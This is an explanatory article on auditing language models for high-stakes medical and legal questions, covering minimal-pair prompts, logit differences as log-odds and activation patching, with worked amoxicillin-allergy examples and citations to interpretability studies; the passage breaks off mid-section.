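# Auditing language models on high-stakes questions with minimal pairs, logit differences and activation patching

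## What does this kind of audit measure?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their replies by repeating this step. People ask them many questions where a wrong answer can do serious harm, and some researchers now audit models on such questions by examining the numbers behind an answer as well as the answer itself. The auditor gives a model two nearly identical prompts and measures how much higher it scores the correct answer than an incorrect one. Here, the model's "preference" means this difference in scores and implies nothing about wishes or beliefs. The auditor then copies parts of the internal computation from one run into the other to find where the preference arises.

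High-stakes questions are usually about medicine, law or finance, the fields that *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for factual accuracy, treats as high-risk. Questions about emergencies also belong in this group. Many people ask ChatGPT about health. TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* reports the company's own count, and OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) adds that most health conversations in the US take place outside clinic hours, when a doctor is harder to reach. OpenAI says in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that ChatGPT has "never been a substitute for professional legal or medical advice", but some users will treat it as one.

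### What accuracy leaves out

Medical knowledge in language models is usually tested with multiple-choice exams, and current models appear to do very well on them. *From Small to Large* (2026) ran twelve current models on four medical benchmarks, and the strongest beat the human-expert baseline on two of them. The study also gave the models only the four answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models did this for about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that many of the questions were in their training data. Easy questions are also easier to guess from their options, so this figure is at best a rough measure of memorisation. Still, it makes it hard to treat the exam scores as a measure of medical competence alone.

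Clear-cut cases can also make a model look better than it is. In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested the consumer tool ChatGPT Health on simulated emergencies. It handled textbook emergencies correctly, but across all the emergencies it recommended too little urgency in 52% of cases, according to NDTV.

An auditor wants to know how firmly a model prefers the right answer. An exam gives the same mark to a model that slightly prefers the right answer and one that strongly prefers it, even though a small change of wording might change the first model's answer. The auditor also wants to know what the preference depends on. For instance, many drug names have an ending that marks their class, such as "-olol" for beta blockers. Using invented names, *What's in a Name?* (2026) found that models use such affixes as a shortcut. A model that does this will be right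 about most real drugs but can be wrong when a name is misleading.

Other evaluations also measure more than accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) scores models on seven criteria, including calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and robustness to typos. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for measuring more than accuracy on leases, where the correctness of an answer, the evidence for it and the decision to answer at all can fail independently. These evaluations measure a model's output but do not locate the preference inside the model. Two quite different computations, one that uses the patient's allergy and one that ignores it, can produce the same correct answer.

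### From a question to a score

Take the prompt "Is amoxicillin safe for a patient allergic to penicillin? Answer:". The correct continuation is "No", because amoxicillin is itself a penicillin.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "safe" is usually one token, while a rarer name can take several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Llama model that needs four for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model's layers update one after another. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still study because it is manageable, has 12 layers.

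Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block (also known as an MLP). Attention heads move information between token positions, and a head working at one position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. In the example, the answer depends on the word "penicillin", but the model computes its next token at the end of the prompt, so one or more heads must bring the information there. The feed-forward block transforms the information at one position at a time. If what researchers have found for facts about landmarks carries over to drugs, feed-forward blocks in the middle layers help to supply the fact that amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin family.

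Neither component overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its output to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is any vector the model computes at a particular layer and position, such as the whole residual stream there or the output of a single head. Because the parts are added together, it makes sense to ask how much one of them contributed.

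After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" has a logit of 14 and "Yes" a logit of 12. "No" is then *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable as "Yes", whatever the other logits are. But if "It", as the start of "It depends", has a logit of 16, then "No" has a probability of at most about 12% and "Yes" less than 2%, so the model will most likely write neither.

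### The three parts of the method

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the detail whose effect the auditor wants to test. Changing "penicillin" to "ibuprofen" in the example changes the right answer from "No" to "Yes", since an ibuprofen allergy doesn't rule out amoxicillin. Any change in the scores comes from that one word, because the rest of the prompt is the same. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as answering "No" to anything containing "allergic", would pass on the first prompt but fail on the second. The clean prompt is the one for which the designated answer ("No") is right, and the other is the corrupted prompt. Published medical pairs are similar. For example, *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) asks which of two compounds is a vasoconstrictor, then changes "vasoconstrictor" to "bronchoconstrictor".

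The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen incorrect one, here "No" minus "Yes". The auditor uses the same subtraction for both prompts, so a model that takes the allergy into account should score above zero on the clean prompt and below zero on the corrupted one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this metric to others, partly because it cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to give a yes-or-no answer. They also warn that it can produce a false positive, because the difference also grows when the incorrect answer's logit falls, which can happen simply because an experiment has damaged the model.

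Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The auditor runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. If the score moves from "Yes" towards "No" although the prompt still reads "ibuprofen", that activation carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. The choice of pair determines what that difference is. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the same prompt locates where it handles the language.

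### Where the method came from

Linguists used minimal pairs long before they had language models to test. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) applied them to LSTMs, an older type of network. It compared the probabilities of "are" and "is" after openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the singular "cabinet" could mislead the model. It used hard sentences because most sentences are easy, and the same reasoning applies to audits. A network given only the nouns of each sentence could still predict around 95% of verbs correctly. With a single misleading noun between the subject and the verb, a large Google language model of the time was wrong in 28.5% of cases.

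In *BLiMP* (2019), Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues turned this into a large test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" against "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Length and word choice also affect a sentence's probability, so the team generated the pairs from templates that hold both nearly constant. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objected that the templates often yield monotonous and implausible sentences. Warstadt and colleagues had already partly answered this by arguing that an odd sentence is equally odd in both versions, so the difference between them still reflects the grammar. That defence seems fair for grammar but is weaker for medicine, where the auditor cares how the model treats realistic patients.

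These tests measured only the model's output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied mediation analysis, a technique from causal statistics, to a model's internal components. Mediation analysis separates the direct effect of a treatment from the effect that passes through an intermediate step. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, the aspirin also affects their health. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step. In one example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" at 22.4% and "he" at 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these figures to 2.4% and 31.5%. The researchers then left "nurse" in the prompt, set one component to the value it had taken under "man", and measured how much the ratio of "he" to "she" changed. They found that much of the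 gender effect passed through relatively few components.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the terms "clean run" and "corrupted run" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", then restored single activations to their clean values. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Researchers have since largely replaced the noise with a second prompt, which lets them choose exactly which information to change.

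*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) combines all these parts. The task is to complete a sentence that names two people, such as Mary and John on a trip to a shop, and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". The researchers scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", then worked backwards from the output to find a circuit, a set of cooperating components, made up of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit became a standard reference, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still chose the task because it has a single-token answer and a controlled template, which real medical questions rarely have.

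### Three claims that an audit may make

An auditor who has run a pair and a patch may be tempted to say three things of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that the model prefers this answer to the incorrect one. It rests directly on two logits at one position, so there is little to dispute except the choice of wording and of the incorrect answer. The claim is also narrow, because the logit difference doesn't show how much probability the model gives to other tokens. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the correct name to the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but the mean probability of the correct name was only 49%.

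Claiming that a particular component carries the preference, or that it "causally supports" a behaviour of the network, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) puts it, requires an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence, which has correlations on the lowest rung, interventions above them, and on top what would have happened in one particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. A successful patch shows that intervening at this place changes the output under the tested conditions, but not that the auditor has found *the* mechanism. In the circuit Wang and colleagues studied, for example, backup heads took over the copying once the researchers had disabled the usual ones. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026),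 in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, describe another limit. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether that head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed, though researchers explaining circuits often assume that it would.

A hospital or regulator needs the claim that the model will behave this way in use, and neither of the other two claims implies it. A worried parent will phrase the question differently from the auditor, and the model will reply in paragraphs. A model may also represent information internally without using it in its reply. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a model missed 79 of 144 hazard cases despite what the title calls "near-perfect internal representations". Even multiple-choice results are hard to carry over to free-text answers. On questions about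 Colombian law, the best model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) chose the right option 90.5% of the time, while its free-text answers scored 0.447 out of 1 for correctness. The two scores measure different things on different questions, so the gap between them is not an estimate of lost knowledge, but nobody could have calculated the second score from the first.

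## How is a pair of prompts built and scored?

An auditor can build a minimal pair in three ways. The two prompts can differ in a detail that should reverse the correct answer, as in the amoxicillin example, or in a detail that should not affect it, such as the patient's title. The auditor can also use the same question in both prompts and append a correct answer to one and an incorrect answer to the other.

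### Reversing the correct answer

A pair of prompts with different correct answers shows whether a model uses the detail that changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on clinical questions, gives a typical example. A model chose 1,500 units as the loading dose of heparin, an anti-clotting drug, for a patient weighing 50 kg. When asked for the smallest realistic change that would make 3,000 units correct, it doubled the patient's weight to 100 kg and chose 3,000 units. The study counts a change as valid if it is plausible, limited and moves the answer to the target. This criterion tests consistency, so an auditor who borrows such a pair still needs a clinical source for both doses.

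The changed word can also introduce an unintended cue. "Penicillin" and "amoxicillin" often occur together in texts about allergies, so a model might answer "No" whenever both words appear. An extra prompt about a patient who is allergic to ibuprofen but tolerates penicillin helps check for this, because it contains both words but the correct answer is "Yes".

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, took a similar precaution. Their models had to fill in "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam". A model could do well by linking "so" with "able" and "yet" with "unable". The researchers therefore added sentences about rule-breakers who want to join a team, where "so" calls for "unable".

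Removing every such cue is hard. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a small model weighs near outcomes against distant ones. For one experiment, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts asking whether a goal is short-term or long-term. One pair contrasts cooking a warm dinner for the family with becoming a top chef in the city. They wanted only the time horizon to differ, but acknowledge that the long-term goals also contain more achievement words, such as "top" and "master".

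Researchers who plan to use activation patching often keep only the pairs that the model gets right. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, makes this a condition for patching. The rule makes sense when the aim is to locate a correct preference, but in a safety audit the model's mistakes are findings too. Rios-Sialer and colleagues rejected 40 of their 200 pairs. In 25 of these, the pair was at fault because the goal was ambiguous. In the other 15, the model clearly made a mistake, each time calling a long-term goal short-term.

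Human reviewers can catch ambiguous pairs. For *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a set of Chinese minimal pairs, 50 native speakers judged a sample and agreed with the intended answers 94.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 85.6% for sentences where the answer depended on words such as "himself". Clinicians could check medical pairs in the same way.

### Changing a detail that should not matter

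Changing "Mr." to "Mrs." in a question about a penicillin allergy doesn't change the correct answer, so it shouldn't change the score. If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 1.0, the model still prefers the right answer in both prompts, but the odds in favour of that answer drop from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1.

Another case in *Beyond Accuracy* happens to fit this design. A model tried to turn one tissue finding into another by changing the patient's sex. An automated judge gave the change full marks for plausibility, but the model's answer stayed the same. The study counts this as a failed attempt to flip the answer, though it would count as a pass if the pair were testing an irrelevant detail.

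The auditor needs a medical reason for treating a detail as irrelevant. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) asked a model to invent patients with particular diseases, and for some diseases, including multiple sclerosis, it produced too many women. Multiple sclerosis really is more common in women, so a patient's sex is weak evidence for that diagnosis, and a model that gives it a little weight is not necessarily biased. But sex has no bearing on whether someone with a penicillin allergy can take amoxicillin.

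This design is awkward to combine with patching. Researchers usually express a patch's effect as a share of the gap between the two prompts' scores. If the model behaves well, that gap is close to zero, so the share means little. For example, with a gap of 0.1, a random change of 0.05 looks like a 50% effect.

### Appending an answer

*Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (Bahador, 2025) kept the question fixed and changed the answer that followed it. The model was GPT-2, further trained on 9,958 medical abstracts that often mention epilepsy. One question asked what certain bursts of abnormal brain activity between seizures are associated with. The clean prompt continued with the correct answer, "Increased seizure risk in both focal and generalized epilepsy", and the corrupted prompt replaced "Increased seizure risk" with "Cognitive dysfunction risk". The score was the average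 logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the incorrect answer's tokens, both taken at the end of the prompt. It was 0.76 for the clean prompt and −0.34 for the corrupted one.

The model has already read an answer by that point, so its logits there predict what comes after the answer. The score therefore measures how likely the answer's words are to appear next, not which answer the model would have given. A second example, about what an abbreviation stands for, shows how hard the scores are to interpret. The score was 2.19 after the correct answer and still 0.97 after the incorrect one, so the corrupted prompt did not reverse the supposed preference.

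Appending an answer is more useful for testing how a model responds to a proposal, such as a treatment the user suggests. The auditor can add "Is this answer correct?" and compare the logits of "Yes" and "No" to measure whether the model detects the error. The auditor can also score the answer's own tokens as the model processes them, which gives a sequence margin.

### Matching the tokens

Patching requires each token position to have the same role in both prompts. If the model split "penicillin" into three tokens and "ibuprofen" into two, every later word would be one position earlier in the second prompt, and the auditor would copy the activation for one word onto another. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace key words with similar ones of equal token length.

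Matching word counts, as Bhattacharyya and Wein did, is not always enough, because some words are split into more tokens than others. The goal prompts of Rios-Sialer and colleagues all have exactly 34 tokens, seven of them for the goal. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) used a language model to write 200 pairs and included equal token length in the instructions. An auditor who generates pairs this way should still count the tokens with the tested model's tokenizer, since tokenizers differ.

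Matching limits which words an auditor can test. *What's in a Name?* compared real drug names with invented ones and kept only sets in which the names and the full prompts matched in length. It also required the probability of the right answer to differ by more than 0.1 between the fully real and the fully invented version, which left 168 sets. Such a sample may leave out a drug whose name has an unusual number of tokens, even if a mistake about that drug would be very dangerous.

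When the two prompts must differ in length, the auditor can align them by structure. In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used prompts with fixed headings such as TASK and CONSTRAINT, matched the headings, and mapped the positions between them proportionally. This works less well where one prompt has text that the other lacks. In one pair, the prompts had 166 and 142 tokens because only the first included a deadline, and the method matched the deadline's tokens with those of an unrelated instruction.

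### Single-token answers in both orders

The answers should be single tokens because the logit difference compares two tokens at one position. Drug names often span several tokens. If "methadone" and "methotrexate" both began with the token "meth", their first tokens could not tell them apart. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* also avoids drug names as answers because a question about a drug class may have many correct answers. The researchers instead offered two options and scored the letters A and B.

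In many tokenizers, "No" with a space before it is a different token from "No" without one, so the auditor must score the form that the model would produce after "Answer:".

Labelling the options with letters adds a problem, because a model may favour one letter whatever it stands for. Testing both orders separates this preference from the preference for the content. Suppose the correct option's logit is higher than the incorrect one's by 3.4 when the correct option is A, but only by 0.6 when it is B. If the two preferences add, the preference for the content is the average, 2.0, and the preference for the letter A is half the gap, 1.4. An auditor who tested only the first order would report odds of 30 to 1 instead of about 7 to 1. For this reason, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) averages over the order of the option labels in its patching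 experiments.

The two separate results are still worth reporting, because an average can hide the fact that a model chooses by position. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered their model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first option could meet. The model mostly chose by position, so it picked the larger sum about half the time, as it would have by guessing. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers also varied the options' labels, using seven pairs that included letters, numbers and symbols.

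Word answers have a similar weakness. Half of the goal prompts asked whether a goal was "short-term or long-term" and the other half reversed the phrase. For short-term goals, the average logit difference in favour of "short-term" was 13.6 when that option came last and 11.8 when it came first. These averages come from separate sets of pairs, so the order may not be the only cause of the gap.

### The logit difference as log-odds

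The logit difference, correct minus incorrect, has a direct meaning in terms of probability. Softmax gives each token the probability exp(logit) / Z, where exp(x) is *e* to the power of x and Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

P(correct) / P(incorrect) = exp(logit of correct − logit of incorrect)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

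log [P(correct) / P(incorrect)] = logit of correct − logit of incorrect

The left-hand side is the log-odds between the two answers. It is also the difference between their log-probabilities, so an auditor who can see only log-probabilities can compute the same number.

In the amoxicillin example, suppose the clean prompt, with the penicillin allergy, gives logits of 14.2 for "No" and 11.2 for "Yes". These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative. The difference is 3.0, and exp(3.0) is about 20, so the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of "No". Suppose the corrupted prompt, with the ibuprofen allergy, gives logits of 11.5 for "No" and 13.5 for "Yes". The difference is then −2.0, so the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of "Yes".

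The two scores differ by 5.0, which is the effect of changing the allergy. Their midpoint is 0.5 rather than zero, so this model leans slightly towards "No" whichever allergy the patient has. This lean may be welcome in a cautious assistant, but it doesn't show that the model knows about penicillin.

The logit difference can also be split into contributions from the model's components. The last step multiplies the final vector by a fixed set of weights for each token, so subtracting the weights for "Yes" from those for "No" gives one direction in the residual stream. The further the final vector points in that direction, the larger the difference. Apart from a rescaling step just before the output, the difference is the sum of what each component adds along that direction. Bhattacharyya and Wein used this to measure the contributions of individual layers, and found that attention in several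 layers pushed towards "unable" and in others towards "able", regardless of which answer was correct.

### What other scores hide

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the logit difference with four alternatives. To calculate probabilities for the example, we treat all tokens other than "No" and "Yes" as a single token with a logit of 13.0.

| Score | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "No" | 14.2 | 11.5 |
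| Probability of "No" | 74% | 8% |
| Log-probability of "No" | −0.30 | −2.55 |
| "No" ranks above "Yes" | yes | no |
| Logit difference | 3.0 | −2.0 |

The raw logit has no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to every logit would raise the score for "No" to 19.2 without changing any probability. A component that raises the logits of many tokens can therefore look as if it supports the right answer. Even so, Heimersheim and Nanda find that raw logits tend to work in practice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues preferred them in part of their study because raw logits separate components that promote an answer from those that inhibit it.

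Scoring by probability distorts the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero. If the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of only 3%, no component can lower it by more than 3 points, so a component that works against the right answer is easy to miss. Zhang and Nanda found a case of this, in which the choice of score changed which components patching identified.

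The log-probability avoids that floor but has a ceiling at zero. If the logit of "No" in the clean run rose by another 3, the logit difference would double to 6.0, but the log-probability would rise only from −0.30 to −0.02. The log-probability can also rise when a component raises the logits of "No" and "Yes" equally, which doesn't affect the choice between them.

Accuracy changes only when a patch reverses the model's answer. A patch that moves the logit difference from −2.0 to −0.1 nearly reverses the preference, but the model still answers "Yes", so accuracy stays the same. If a second patch then adds 0.2, the answer changes, and judged by accuracy that patch would appear responsible for the whole reversal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise argues that the logit difference reflects the success of a patch better than a count of reversed answers. Heimersheim and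 Nanda accept accuracy for confirming a finding, since people ultimately care whether the model gets the question right. They advise computing several scores and trusting the logit difference most when the scores conflict.

### What the logit difference hides

One limitation of the logit difference is that it does not show which answer's logit changed. For example, in a corrupted run where "No" has a logit of 11.5 and "Yes" has 13.5, one patch might raise "No" to 13.0 and another might lower "Yes" to 12.0. Both patches change the difference from −2.0 to −0.5. But "No" has a probability of 27% after the first patch and 14% after the second, when other tokens have most of the probability.

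Damage to the model can have the second effect. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the corrupted run usually gives the incorrect answer a high probability, and anything that flattens the distribution lowers it. In the example, a patch that destroyed the preference altogether would raise the difference from −2.0 to zero, two fifths of the way to 3.0, without restoring any information about penicillin.

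The remedy is to report the log-probability of each answer beside the difference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this for their goal questions, patching once with "short" as the clean answer and once with "long". They scaled each score so that a full change to the clean run's value counted as 1. The logit difference scores for the two directions were never more than 0.06 apart at any layer. The separate scores differed more at layer 24, where the patch had achieved 0.47 of the full suppression of the incorrect answer when "short" was correct, but only 0.23 when "long" was correct. This fits the model's 15 clear mistakes, which all went towards "short", although the researchers do not claim to have shown that one causes the other.

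Reporting both log-probabilities also shows when most of the probability is on answers outside the pair, such as "It depends". The option mass, the total probability of the permitted answers, measures this directly.

### Choosing the incorrect answer

The score compares the correct answer with an incorrect one, so it depends partly on which incorrect answer is chosen. For example, a question might ask which drug to give a patient who needs an antibiotic and is allergic to penicillin, with azithromycin as the correct answer. A model might prefer azithromycin to vitamin C by a logit difference of 8.0, or about 3,000 to 1, but to ampicillin by only 0.5, or less than 2 to 1. The first result shows that the model distinguishes an antibiotic from a vitamin. The comparison with ampicillin is the one that matters for safety, because ampicillin is a penicillin.

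Published pairs do not always include such a competitor. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* drew its incorrect options at random. Its question about vasoconstrictors, drugs that narrow blood vessels, offers ergotamine and araldite, which is better known as a glue. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 90% of the study's questions correctly, but with random alternatives this is weak evidence that it can tell apart two drugs that a doctor might confuse. *Beyond Accuracy* has a related weakness. Its target is the first option that differs from the model's original answer, so the order of the options determines which error the study examines.

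In pairs that reverse the correct answer, the incorrect answer to one question must be the correct answer to the other. The example uses Araldite because the dataset lists it as a bronchoconstrictor, a substance that narrows the airways. A yes-or-no question meets this requirement automatically, but it cannot show which wrong drug the model would choose.

An auditor can ask clinicians which error would do the most harm, or look up which wrong answer the model rates highest. These may differ, so it makes sense to score both. Averaging the margins would be a mistake because a large one can hide a small one. For azithromycin, the average of 8.0 and 0.5 is 4.25, which corresponds to odds of about 70 to 1. Yet the margin over ampicillin, the dangerous drug, is only 0.5, so a model choosing between the two drugs in proportion to their probabilities would pick ampicillin 38% of the time.

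## How does activation patching find where a preference arises?

In the amoxicillin example, the model prefers "No" by 3.0 when the patient is allergic to penicillin and "Yes" by 2.0 when the allergy is to ibuprofen. Changing that one word therefore shifts the logit difference by 5.0. To find which activations carry this shift, the auditor runs the model many times on the same two prompts, replacing one activation each time.

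### The procedure

1. Run the model on the clean prompt (penicillin), save its activations and read the logit difference, 3.0.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt (ibuprofen) and read the logit difference, −2.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. The model recomputes everything that depends on it.
4. Read the logit difference again. Suppose it is now 1.5.
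5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other layer and position.

Normalised recovery expresses the result as a share of the swing:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.70

This one activation restores 70% of the difference between the two runs, although the prompt still reads "ibuprofen".

The sweep gives a grid with one recovery value for each layer and position, some of which the auditor knows in advance. Recovery is exactly 0 at every position before the changed word, because the model has read the same text in both runs. It is 1 at the changed word before the first layer, because patching there amounts to changing the word itself. It is also 1 at the last position after the last layer, because the model computes the logits from that vector alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove more generally in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying all positions of one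 layer reproduces the clean run exactly if the prompts have the same length and their positions line up. The auditor can test the code against these known values. The layers where recovery fades at "penicillin" and rises at the end of the prompt are the most informative, because attention heads move the information there.

The same procedure works for smaller parts of the model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching layers, heads and single neurons as one kind of intervention at different scales. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller parts. Their last step is path patching, which lets the patched component affect only one chosen later component. This can show whether a head that attends to "penicillin" affects the answer directly or through another head.

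### Values above 1, values below 0 and small gaps

If a patch raises the logit difference to 4.0, recovery is 1.20, and the patched run prefers "No" more strongly than the clean run does. This can happen when the clean run contains components that push in opposite directions and the patch restores only the ones that favour "No". Tanyel and Ayvaz tested Pythia-410m, a small research model, on the sentiment of film reviews and found that copying the residual stream at the adjective and the verb restored about 120% of the swing at layers 14 and 15. A recovery above 1 can therefore be a real result, but it must be an error when the patch covers a whole layer.

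Recovery is negative when a patch moves the score away from the clean run. A patched difference of −3.0 gives a recovery of −0.20, so the clean activation pushes the model towards "Yes" more than the one it replaced. Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small with two heads of this kind, which lower the score of the correct name.

Dividing by the swing makes recovery unreliable when the swing is small. Suppose nine pairs each have a swing of 5.0 and a recovery of 0.70. In a tenth pair, the swing is only 0.1 and the patch moves the score by 1.0, so its recovery is 10. The average recovery over the ten pairs is then 1.63. The auditor should set a minimum swing before patching and drop the pairs below it. Dividing the average change by the average swing, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do, also helps, and gives 0.72 for these ten pairs.

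*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter filter and keeps only pairs in which the corrupted prompt makes the model predict wrongly. In a medical audit, either filter removes the pairs in which the model ignores the patient's allergy, because the model's score hardly changes between the prompts. The auditor should still count these pairs and report them as failures.

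### Testing whether a component is enough or needed

So far, the auditor has copied clean activations into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the preference. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the component is needed to keep the preference. In noising, the score starts at 3.0, and a patch that lowers it to 2.0 removes a fifth of the swing.

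Denoising and noising can give different results. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds only to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output has no effect while "Peace" is still missing. Noising also finds the head, because corrupting either component stops the model from writing "Prize".

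Noising, when it corrupts one component at a time, can miss components that do the same job. Suppose two heads each bring the word "penicillin" to the end of the prompt, and either is enough to produce the preference. Restoring one head restores the preference, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. An auditor who ran only the noising test would conclude that neither head matters. Patching both heads together would correct this.

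Backup heads, which take over when the usual ones fail, also make a head's contribution look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.6.

High recovery at one layer doesn't show that the preference begins there. An activation from layer 20 of the clean run contains the results of the 19 layers before it, so patching it in can restore the answer even if the important step happened in layer 8. Comparing the recovery with that from earlier layers and other positions helps narrow down where the step happened.

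### How the corruption and the score changed the result

Early patching studies corrupted the prompt in different ways and used different scores. Zhang and Nanda tested whether these differences mattered by repeating part of the work of Meng and colleagues, who had added random noise to the subject of a sentence and found that restoring middle feed-forward layers recovered facts. Using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject either with noise or by replacing it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They then restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time.

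The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was hardly visible with a replaced subject. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

The choice of score affected where the model seemed to recall a fact. Zhang and Nanda used prompts with replaced subjects and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. The last token had 4.33 times the effect when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Probability therefore suggests that the model recalls the fact mainly at the end of the name, while logit difference suggests that the middle matters almost as much.

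Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs the model in ways that ordinary text doesn't. Their evidence comes from the task of completing a sentence with the right name. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name gave it 58% of their attention on average. With a replaced name, the pattern was the same but with the two names exchanged. With noise, the heads split their attention between the names, at 26% and 21%. They do not dismiss the results obtained with noise, and in some arithmetic tasks the replaced prompts gave the sharper peak.

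Restoring several layers at once also exaggerated the peak, which was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. A result for a group of layers is therefore weak evidence about any single layer in it.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, and using the logit difference rather than probability. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer replacement, and add that noise may not corrupt the prompt, because the model can still answer correctly with slightly less of it. Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Tanyel and Ayvaz have since used replaced inputs and the logit difference on models of up to 32 billion. Replacement also suits an audit better because noise removes the allergy without substituting another, so the corrupted prompt has no correct answer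 of its own.

### The corrupted prompt determines what patching can find

As the example of the Colosseum and the Louvre showed, patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In the amoxicillin pair, both prompts mention amoxicillin before the allergy, so the activations at that word are identical and patching them gives a recovery of 0. The sweep therefore can't show where the model retrieves the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin. To find that, the auditor would have to keep the penicillin allergy in both prompts and change the drug in one, for instance to azithromycin.

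Multiple-choice questions need even more care, because the model has to choose an option and then name its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated these steps with two kinds of corrupted prompt. One of their clean prompts states that an object is white and asks for its colour, with "white" as option A. In one corrupted version, the correct option swaps letters with another option, and in the other, the two options keep their letters but swap contents.

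The researchers patched the residual stream at the line break after an option. Because the options no longer matched, they copied activations between options with either the same content or the same letter. The table shows the average recovery.

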